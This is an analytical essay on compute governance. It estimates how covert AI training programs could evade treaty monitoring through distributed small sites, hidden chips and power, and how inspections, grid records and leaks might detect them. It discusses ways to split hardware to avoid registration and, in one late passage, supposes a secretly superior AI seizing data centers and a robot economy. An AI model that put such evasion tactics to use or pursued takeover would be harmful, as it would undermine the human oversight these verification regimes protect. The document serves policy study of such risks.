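Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a test with a larger model of 100 billion weights. The test split the model among 48 chips in different places, so no participant needed enough memory for all of it. The chips trained at about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center. But the test lasted only two days and used roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B, so it provides little evidence about the quality of a finished model.

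The compute used in distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI doubts that distributed runs will catch up this decade, mainly because the small companies and volunteers behind them cannot gather enough chips. A government that already owned the chips would not have this problem.

Spreading training over many small sites would make it less efficient. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training at one site to get the same result.

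### What a program of small sites could train

MIRI's draft counts chips that are networked to work together as one cluster, so it would be illegal to split a larger program into sites within the registration threshold of 16 H100e. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the rule would be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small site, its operator could deny that it was part of anything larger.

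*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates such a program. Each site has at most 16 H100e and a connection of 100 megabits per second, and the run can last up to 740 days. The limit on duration is 1/(g₁ + g₂ + g₃), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A run that started later, with better technology and more money, would overtake any run longer than this. At today's growth rates the limit would be about four and a half months, but Rahman expects a halt to slow all three kinds of growth.

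The simulator reduces the program's raw compute in two stages. The first accounts for the losses from spreading training over many sites. Exchanging results less often loses 2 to 10 percent of the compute, and compressing them loses about 1 percent. The largest loss usually occurs because copies of the model trained on different text diverge, so averaging them wastes some of the work. After these losses, between 15 and 90 percent of the compute remains in Rahman's scenarios.

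The second stage accounts for memory. A small site can hold only a small model, which the developer has to train on far more text than is ideal for its size. This stage produces a figure for quality-adjusted compute, the amount of compute that one well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

| Compute after scattering losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
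|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is the most awkward for MIRI's draft because two sites that each look legal could together exceed the ban's limit. The program in the second row costs about three times as much as a single cluster would.

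Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as those at the current frontier, but the quality-adjusted figures support a weaker conclusion. The program in the last row costs almost nine times as much as the one above it and gains only 75 percent more quality-adjusted compute. That total is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, because developers often overtrain small models on purpose to make them cheaper to run. But the model in the last row is overtrained about 50-fold.

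The $441 million program would contain about 10,000 H100e. Its quality-adjusted compute is only about 5 percent of its raw compute, so about 500 H100e in one building could train an equally good model in the same time. Satellites would not be able to pick out a building that small. Dividing the chips into sites of 16 therefore protects the developer mainly from registration rules, and lets it deny wrongdoing if inspectors find a site.

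The larger estimates are uncertain. Rahman based the efficiency losses on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. The simulator also assumes that the developer never runs out of good training text. On the other hand, Covenant-72B compressed its exchanges 146-fold with little loss of quality, while the simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression.

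### Adding a memory threshold

Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so a site can stay under 16 H100e and still hold a large model. In April 2026, MIRI therefore proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The 34-site and 625-site programs in the table would both break this rule.

The new threshold would cut the largest model an unregistered site can train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. A developer would have to overtrain a smaller model or divide a larger one among sites, which requires more communication. MIRI expects this to nearly double the cost of a frontier-scale program and require five times as many sites. Rahman also expects five times as many sites, but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The increase in sites may matter more than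 the added cost, because every site needs equipment, premises and people. Ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers would stay below the threshold.

Declared data centers could also contribute to a forbidden run. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of declared chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but not exchange training results. The limit would have to be low, given that Lidin and colleagues assumed upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second.

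### What electricity records can reveal

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether American electricity records could expose sites of 16 to 2,048 chips. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 20 households, so Parshall rules out household meters, which leaves commercial and industrial ones.

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half their peak, but a training site runs around the clock, so its average stays close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak. If the same share held for all 492,000 buildings of that size in the country, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check.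 But a 16-chip site uses less than 50 kilowatts, and the sample doesn't measure false alarms among buildings that small.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. The utility compared the power entering each part of the grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. But this comparison reveals only stolen power, so a covert developer could avoid detection this way by paying for its electricity.

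A site that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to find, and it does not show up directly in grid records. Parshall instead estimates how many random inspections would be needed to find one. About 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much power as 16 chips and so could host that many, but fewer than 1,000 could host 2,048.

The table shows how many inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one covert site within two years. It assumes that memory does not limit the developer and that inspectors never overlook a site they visit.

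| Training compute | Sites of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Sites of 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

If inspectors visit a fraction *f* of the possible hosts, they miss all *n* covert sites with a probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 131 covert sites, they need to visit only 2.3 percent of the hosts to reduce that probability to 5 percent. Larger programs are therefore easier to catch. American workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year, so Parshall considers the workload feasible for most runs but acknowledges that inspectors might miss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If small sites could also be hidden at much larger hosts, that run would require about 40,000 inspections a year. By the same formula, a two-site run of 10²⁴ FLOP would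 require about 91,000. If inspectors overlook half of the covert sites they visit, they need twice as many inspections to catch a program of a dozen or more sites. At that rate of error, visiting every possible host once would give them only a 75 percent chance of catching the two-site run.

Parshall's count of 131 sites for 10²⁶ FLOP is far below Rahman's 4,706. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator, with connections ten times as fast and a smaller penalty for dividing the work. Inspectors would need only about 75 visits a year if there were 4,706 sites, so it is more cautious to plan inspections around the lower count. The memory threshold matters more for larger runs. In Parshall's results, it raises the number of 16-chip sites from 13 to 15 at 10²⁵ FLOP, from 131 to 298 at 10²⁶ and from 1,313 to 33,838 at 10²⁷.

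The study does not cover sites that generate their own power, and it assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data.

### How the risks add up

A program with *n* sites stays hidden only if every site does. If each site has a yearly detection hazard of *h*, its chance of staying hidden for *T* years is exp(−*hT*). If the risks are independent, the chance that all *n* sites stay hidden is exp(−*nhT*), so the program's total hazard is *n·h*. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 H100e among sites, using invented hazards.

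| Sites | Hazard per site | Total hazard per year | Chance that all stay hidden for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 82% |
| 625 | 0.1% | 62.5% | 29% |

Splitting lowers the total hazard when the hazard at each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Suppose a site's hazard is proportional to its size raised to the power *k*. Dividing the same chips among *n* sites then multiplies the total hazard by *n*^(1−*k*). If *k* is 2, ten sites have a tenth of the hazard of one, but if *k* is 0.5, they have about three times the hazard. Splitting is more likely to lower the total when it makes each site too small for satellites to recognize. Once sites are that small, further splitting probably raises the total, because every site still needs somebody to provide the space, install the chips and repair them. Splitting also makes training less efficient,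 so the developer needs more chips, and therefore more sites, for the same result.

Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could maintain 130 sites. But hosts, electricians and internet providers might notice something unusual. If two people per site knew about a 625-site program, and each had a 1 in 4,080 chance of exposing it each year (Grimes's highest rate), the chance of two years without a leak would be 54 percent. It would be 92 percent for the 175-person program in one building described earlier.

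These figures assume that finding one site exposes the whole program, which may be wrong. Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo kept training after entire groups of chips failed, so a developer could lose a few sites and continue. In the 625-site example, inspectors would find fewer than one site a year on average. If only one discovery in ten led them to the rest, the hazard for the whole program would fall from 62.5 percent to about 6 percent a year, well below that of the single large site. Rahman expects that evidence from even one site could expose the others, and recommends inspecting suspected sites together. Nobody has tested how often investigators could connect the sites, which is probably the most important unknown in judging a scattered program.

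### Private developers and states

Rahman rates whistleblower programs and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers, and the memory threshold and short-notice inspections as moderately effective. A company that spent $441 million on chips would also risk attracting financial investigators. A private group could more easily afford the two-site program, which costs $1.6 million and is also the hardest to find by random inspection.

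Rahman lowers the rating for the registry to medium and for whistleblower programs to low when they are used against states. A state also controls its own electricity records and could withhold or falsify them. If a rival were limited to 18 inspections a year, the New START quota, and chose at random among 235,000 possible hosts, it would have about a 2 percent chance of finding at least one of 131 sites in two years.

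But a state has little reason to use such small sites. It could link a few medium-sized ones, which is why Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even data centers with around 5,000 chips. Eight data centers of 10,000 H100e each, after the 1.5-fold loss for eight sites, could do the work of about 53,000 H100e in one place, although each would be near the lower limit of what satellites can recognize. Distributed training could therefore remove much of the limit that satellites place on a state program, but the state would need about 27,000 more H100e than it would at a single site, and a good chip registry would make those harder to obtain.

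## How much compute could stay hidden

Hiding from one kind of observer often makes a program more visible to another, so any estimate of how much compute could stay hidden has to account for all the signs together. Plan A gives the most detailed estimate, starting with chips.

### What the Plan A estimate covers

Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, estimates how much computing power China could secretly divert before a deal with the United States took effect. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with an 80 percent interval of about 200,000 to 2.8 million. That interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2029, which in the scenario is about 200 million H100e, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. Plan A is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project presents the effects it describes as predictions of what would happen if governments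 adopted it.

The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Astral Codex Ten explains that in the scenario, America makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their interests and cheat when it suits them. With a less capable American government, China could presumably hide more compute.

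A diversion counts as successful if the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. Chips therefore count as hidden even if American analysts are fairly sure which warehouse holds them. A government that feared the consequences of suspicion alone would have to keep its diversion below these figures.

The estimate leaves out American cheating. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. Seven American companies own 78 percent. If the United States could hide the same share of its compute as China, its covert program would be about six times as large, or more than 9 million H100e. American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make that harder, but China would still want its own estimate of what the United States could hide before signing an agreement.

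In an online discussion of Plan A, one commenter doubted that either country would cheat, arguing that governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would be too frightened to run a secret project. Another replied that each country could still gain power by going a little further than the other. On this view, fear leads governments to agree on a lower limit, but they are still tempted to exceed it.

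In one branch of the scenario, China cheats with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the world's stock. This is a fairly small program by the planners' own estimate, which has a median three times as large.

### Whether the program would last

The median of 1.5 million H100e covers only the diversion of chips, and observers would then have years to find the program that used them. One of the planners gave a covert program about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The same planner gave the deal about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then, which makes open breakdown the greater danger.

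The planners give three reasons for the low figure. The program would be hard to hide. Its researchers would have trouble using the best legal AI systems, because the providers would monitor how customers used them. And it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that each leading developer had before the deal.

For these reasons, it is hard to tell what detection hazard the planners have in mind. If a program that stayed hidden were certain to succeed by 2040, a 10 percent chance of success over the eleven years from 2029 would imply a hazard of about 21 percent a year. If it had only an even chance of succeeding in time, the hazard would be about 15 percent a year. A reader who thinks the program would advance faster than the planners expect would therefore need to raise the 10 percent, even if they keep the same assumptions about detection.

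The hazard would probably also change over time. The planners expect lie detectors and better methods of checking AI workloads to make them very confident by 2040 that no covert program exists. Even without these tools, they think observers would very likely find a program of 500,000 H100e, but they are less sure. If the hazard was 5 percent a year for six years and then rose to 40 percent, a program would still have a 10 percent chance of staying hidden until 2040. Its chance of lasting the first six years would be 74 percent, compared with 28 percent at a constant hazard of 21 percent. If the better tools arrived late, a program that needed only six years could finish before observers had them.

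Leaks alone could produce a hazard of this size. Suppose the program divided 500,000 H100e among five sites, each with the 30 managers and officials assumed earlier for a large program, and had one research team of 290. About 440 people would know its purpose. At Grimes's highest leak rate, 1 in 4,080 per person per year, the chance of keeping the secret for eleven years would be 31 percent. With 1.5 million H100e at 15 sites, about 740 people would know, and the chance would fall to 14 percent. At Grimes's lowest rate, a program of either size would almost certainly stay secret.

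The hidden chips would also wear out. If they lasted five years on average and the developer could not replace them, a stock of 1.5 million H100e would shrink to about 550,000 after five years and 170,000 by 2040. If only 3 percent failed each year, about 1.1 million would remain in 2040. MIRI's researchers expect wear to reduce the number of unmonitored chips but know of no good estimate of how fast.

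*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) reports that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while preparing the scenario, and that they remained substantially uncertain. The published interval may therefore hide some disagreement about the model itself. Larsen thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably.

### How the other estimates compare

The table lists other researchers' estimates of related quantities, with power converted to chips at 1.2 kilowatts per H100 and "hundreds of megawatts" read as 200 to 900.

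| Source | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips that investigators could not trace, a rough upper bound | About 1 million H100e | 5% of 20 million |
| MIRI | Chips that would escape monitoring under its draft treaty | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e | 0.05% to 2.5% of 20 million |
| Scher and Thiergart | Power that a state could supply in secret | Hundreds of megawatts, or 170,000 to 750,000 H100s | Not applicable |
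| Plan A team | Chips that China could divert without clear proof | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e | 0.1% to 1.4% of 200 million |

MIRI's range is a guess by one of its researchers, who stresses that nobody knows the true number. It looks much more optimistic than Plan A's mainly because the two proposals start at different times. As a share of the world's chips, MIRI's upper figure is higher than Plan A's. If MIRI's shares still applied in 2029, between 100,000 and 5 million H100e would escape monitoring.

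The starting date therefore matters at least as much as the difference between the two groups. One member of the Plan A team also favors an early start, because a covert program would be more worrying if AI systems were already doing much of the research when the deal began.

MIRI's researchers expect some chips to stay hidden but think there would probably be too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence. Their argument also relies on inspectors, who would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and check the code against a list of approved methods. A covert program could not test new methods at scale on declared chips, so it would have to use its hidden chips for experiments as well as for training.

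This argument is convincing near the bottom of MIRI's range, where a program with 10,000 H100e would have little compute left for a large training run after its experiments. It is weaker at 500,000 H100e, more than four times the 115,000 H100s that a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy for 100 days. Limiting a program of that size would depend more on the restrictions on research.

The uncertainty also makes it harder to test what a covert program might achieve. Inspectors could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with the same number of chips, but they would have to decide whether to give it 10,000 H100e or 500,000. Too small a project would falsely reassure them, while a larger one might create the AI that the treaty was meant to prevent. The MIRI researcher who discusses the idea takes no firm position on it.

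### How much power the hidden chips would need

At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, the scenario's covert program would draw 600 megawatts. The median program would draw 1,800 megawatts, which is 1.4 times the IT power of Colossus 2. But a program in 2029 would probably have newer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. At that pace, Colossus 2's 0.84 kilowatts per H100e would fall to about 0.2 kilowatts after three more years.

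| Type of chip | Power for 500,000 H100e | Power for 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as in Inner Mongolia | 1,050 MW | 3,150 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 600 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Nvidia chips, as at Colossus 2 | 420 MW | 1,260 MW |
| Chips three years more advanced than those at Colossus 2 | 100 MW | 300 MW |

Scher and Thiergart consider it feasible, though not trivial, for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts in secret for a distributed training run. Their example is 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers. They think a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than a single site.

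At about 6 megawatts per site, the scenario's covert program would need 100 data centers and the median program 300. A state would have trouble keeping so many sites secret, even if satellites could not recognize any of them. With the most advanced chips in the table, each site could hold about 30,000 H100e, so the smaller program would need 17 sites and the larger one 50.

### Which sign limits each developer first

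For a great power with efficient chips, chip records are probably a tighter limit than electricity. At 0.2 kilowatts per H100e, a secret supply of 200 to 900 megawatts could run between 1 million and 4.5 million H100e. The planners think China could probably not divert more than 2.8 million.

If China has to rely on less efficient chips, it might instead have more hidden chips than it could safely switch on. With chips like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, the same 200 to 900 megawatts could run only about 95,000 to 430,000 H100e. Export controls could therefore limit a covert program even if they failed to limit the number of chips, by making each unit of compute easier to detect.

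How much compute could stay hidden also depends on China's total stock, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The scenario's covert program would take 18 percent of that and the median program more than half, which companies and researchers would surely notice. If China still had an eighth of the world's compute when the world total reached 200 million H100e, the two programs would take 2 and 6 percent of China's stock. The true shares would be higher because ChinaTalk's figure includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use through the cloud, which Beijing cannot move to a secret site.

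Once a great power has the chips and electricity for a covert program, its staff become the main risk of detection. It can stop buying chips and finish its buildings, but it needs staff for as long as the program runs.

A smaller state's first obstacle would be buying the chips. IFP reports prices of $27,000 to $34,000 for Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but about the same processing speed. At those prices, 500,000 chips would cost $13.5 billion to $17 billion, and the state would have to import all of them. The unexplained gap at Megaspeed was a tenth of that size, about 50,000 chips, and was still discovered.

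If a small state obtained the chips, electricity would be the next problem. A load of 600 megawatts uses about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year, nearly two-thirds of what Estonia consumes. The grid operator would almost certainly notice it, as would neighboring countries that traded electricity with the state. A program of 20,000 H100s would draw only 24 megawatts, so at that size the state would mainly have to worry about being exposed by chip sellers or informers.

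A private group would usually run out of money before its program became large enough to detect in overhead imagery. With $50 million, it could buy about 1,600 H100s, which would draw 2 megawatts. Its chip supplier would be the most likely to notice the program. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among server listings that gave a quantity, the average was about 1,200 chips, so one dealer might supply most of the program's chips. Buying 500,000 chips would take the combined stock of more than 400 such dealers.

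Rich criminal organizations might be an exception. A reader of MIRI's proposal asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has money, smuggling routes and experience hiding from governments, from running a covert program. A MIRI researcher replied that governments would try to keep chips from cartels, as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction, and that few people have the necessary skills. With $1 billion, a cartel could buy about 32,000 H100s, which would draw 39 megawatts. If the cartel kept that many chips at one site and did not disguise the cooling equipment, satellites could recognize it.

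### How preparation and enforcement change the answer

The planners assume that China has one year to prepare. A simple model can show how much the length of preparation matters. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of about 2.15 a year, from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later. Suppose also that a developer can divert a fixed share of all chips shipped while it prepares, and that it would be detected if it diverted more. To match the planners' median of 1.5 million H100e in one year, the share has to be 1.4 percent. The table halves this share for stricter enforcement and doubles it for weaker enforcement.

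| Preparation | Chips shipped worldwide | Hidden with strict enforcement (0.7%) | Hidden with the planners' median (1.4%) | Hidden with weak enforcement (2.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 64 million H100e | 0.45 million | 0.9 million | 1.8 million |
| One year | 107 million H100e | 0.75 million | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |
| Two years | 157 million H100e | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |

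Doubling the preparation time from one year to two raises the amount of hidden compute by less than half, because the industry grows so fast that most chips are recent. Enforcement has a larger effect, since doubling the share of chips a developer can divert doubles the total. With strict enforcement and only six months to prepare, the total falls to roughly the 500,000 H100e in the scenario.

The model probably understates the value of early preparation, because records from before anyone expected a deal may have more gaps. A developer that started early could also take fewer chips from each shipment, or set up undeclared production. But a longer effort would involve more people and give them more time to talk.

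Present-day enforcement appears weaker than anything in the table. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers got about 3 percent of the world's AI compute into China. The planners are therefore counting on much better enforcement than export controls have achieved so far.

MIRI's researchers think enforcement would improve if leaders came to see superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They expect that governments would spend billions on verification, demand more intrusive inspections, and might threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a country that could not prove its compliance. That is plausible, but a covert developer would divert chips during the year before the deal, when many of these measures would not yet exist.

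Larsen lists as an open question whether governments or private actors could soon do anything to make covert programs much less viable. Better records of chip deliveries are an obvious candidate, since governments could require them without waiting for a treaty.

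## How far hidden programs would trail the legal frontier

The covert program in the Plan A scenario has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the world's AI compute in 2029. The danger depends on what those chips could train and how it would compare with the AI that everyone else may legally build.

### What 500,000 hidden chips could train

Suppose each H100e can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips reach 40 percent of that peak, and a training run lasts 180 days, or about 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds. The program could then perform

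500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden run would use six times as much.

Many leading models took far less compute to train. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models. Nesov roughly estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for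 Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model due to start training in January 2027.

The table compares these runs with the hidden program. Its last row assumes that the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 until the start of 2029.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 500,000 H100e | H100e needed to finish in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 6 days | Under 16,000 |
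| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 17 days | 48,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 29 days | 80,000 |
| Larger Claude model of 2027 (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 87 days | 240,000 |
| Largest run at the start of 2029, on trend | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 22 years | 22 million |

A tiny share of the world's chips is enough to match a recent frontier run. Grok 4, for example, trained on about 100,000 H100e, or 0.5 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Most chips were used for other work, such as answering users' questions, and many belonged to companies that train no frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

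The first row of the table, at 16,000 H100e, is the most worrying for anyone enforcing a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and 16,000 is near the bottom of that range. backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, and suspects that unmonitored chips may already be dangerous. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows.

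If training compute keeps growing on trend, the largest legal run in 2029 would be about 45 times as big as anything the hidden program could train in 180 days. But the trend may not hold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects growth to slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate by adding chips faster.

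### Why one run is not a program

A developer that used all its compute on one training run would have to get everything right the first time. Frontier companies instead carry out many smaller runs to find out which methods work. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that figure as a monthly rate, and projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. The hidden program could do about 25 a month. It would therefore have about as much computing power as the largest single data center of 2025, while each of its legal competitors would have many larger ones.

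Training also continues after pretraining, the first long run on text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A covert developer could match a legal model's loss and still have a less useful system. Reinforcement learning needs chips to generate the model's attempts as well as to learn from them. Generating synthetic data, which is text that existing models write for new ones to learn from, takes still more chips.

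The people running the program would also want to use its models as researchers. Suppose they used a fifth of their chips, or 100,000 H100e, to run a model with 450 billion active weights, Nesov's guess for recent Claude Opus models. Each token takes about two operations per active weight. If the chips ran at 10 percent of their peak speed, they could produce 11 million tokens a second, enough for about 220,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second.

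Every member of that very large research staff would still need chips for experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, partly because finding them takes so many experiments. The hidden program might soon have more ideas than it had the compute to test.

If the developer gave another fifth of its chips to the final run, the run would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 4's training did. The other three-fifths would have to cover experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. These shares are invented, but outsiders are beginning to get real figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside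 frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute.

AI that helps with research could widen the gap further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up work at one leading company. Outsiders cannot fully check its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. If the speed-up is large, a developer with little compute has two disadvantages, since it can run fewer experiments and fewer AI systems to design them.

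### From a compute ratio to years

A program needs compute for many purposes, so total compute is a better basis for comparison than the size of one run. The Plan A planners expect a covert program to have about a thirtieth of the compute that each leading developer had before the deal. For a program of 500,000 H100e, that implies 15 million H100e per leading developer, or 7.5 percent of the scenario's world total.

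The ratio could easily be different. If a leading developer had 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, it would have 40 to 60 times as much as the covert program. But if China hid the planners' median of 1.5 million H100e, a developer with 15 million would have only ten times as much.

A simple formula converts such a ratio into time. If the compute of leading developers grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by *g*^*L* in *L* years. A program with *R* times less compute is therefore where the leaders were *L* years earlier, where *g*^*L* = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

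*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

With *R* at 30 and *g* at 5, the lag is 3.40 / 1.61, or about 2.1 years. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth of the largest training runs is four- to sixfold a year, which gives a lag of 1.9 to 2.5 years.

But the fivefold figure describes individual training runs, while the 30-fold ratio describes total compute, which has grown more slowly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the Plan A scenario, it grows about 2.15-fold a year between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029.

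| Ratio of compute | Lag if *g* = 5 (largest training runs) | Lag if *g* = 3.3 (world compute since 2022) | Lag if *g* = 2.15 (world compute in Plan A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 30 | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |

A rough calculation supports the longer lag estimates. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's share of 10 to 15 percent was 1.6 to 2.4 million. A covert program with 500,000 H100e in 2029 would have less than a third of what OpenAI had three years earlier. That would put it more than three years behind in total compute, rather than two.

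The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- *Growth after the start.* It gives the lag at one moment. If the legal developers' compute keeps growing and the hidden stock stays the same, the lag in compute increases by a year every year.
- *Time.* A patient developer can train for longer. With *g* at 5, doubling the length of a run makes up about five months of the lag.
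- *Skill and methods.* It treats both sides as equally good at using their chips. A covert program would have fewer researchers to choose from, and could not openly ask for help.
- *The type of chip.* Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. A program with an aging stock of chips would fall behind faster in running AI researchers than its H100e count suggests.

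Most importantly, the formula compares the hidden program with what leading developers could do before the deal, but the deal changes what those developers are allowed to do.

### A frozen frontier and a rising one

Suppose governments had adopted MIRI's draft treaty, which roughly freezes the legal frontier, in December 2026. With 10,000 H100e, the low end of MIRI's guess at what might escape monitoring, a developer could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months and match Grok 4's training run in four years. With 500,000, the high end, it could match that run in a month. The developer would still need good data and methods, and would use some of its compute to find them. But because the legal frontier would barely move, the developer could catch up slowly if nobody discovered it.

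The AI Futures Project raised this problem in an online discussion of a stricter plan, in which governments would dismantle the whole chip industry. One of the planners imagined a covert program with 100,000 chips that made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient during the 2030s. By 2040, it might be a few years from fully automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress. The planner thought the same program would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but did not think it obvious which plan would work better.

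A 10- to 100-fold improvement over ten years equals 26 to 58 percent a year. At that pace, a program that started 30-fold behind a frozen frontier would catch up in 7 to 15 years, if its chips lasted that long.

The critic who had proposed dismantling the industry replied that most of the chips would probably break after about five years, and that superior AI would not bring victory by itself. In a world with little advanced computing, its owners would have to build robots, weapons and more chips, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, a secretly superior AI could try to take over large data centers and a robot economy that already existed. A rising frontier therefore makes a covert program less likely to get ahead, but might make it more dangerous if it did.

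How fast the frontier rises under Plan A is a political choice. Astral Codex Ten describes the aim as a middle speed, slow enough to avoid dangerous AI or social upheaval. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Legal developers would thus take about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, to make the progress that an unrestricted leader would have made in one.

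That gives a covert program more of a chance than the 30-fold ratio suggests. If it started 2.1 years behind, it would have to make 3.1 years' worth of unrestricted progress in the same eleven years, which is a little over a quarter of the unrestricted pace. If it started 4.4 years behind, it would need about half the unrestricted pace. Even a quarter might be too much, because unrestricted developers owed much of their speed to buying several times more compute each year, and the hidden program would have to progress almost entirely through better algorithms.

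The planners try to keep covert programs from getting new algorithms. In their scenario, regulators hold back new algorithms, and legal AI improves mainly because developers use more compute. A covert program can copy an algorithm but not a legal data center, so it should fall further behind when the frontier advances through compute than when it advances through better algorithms.

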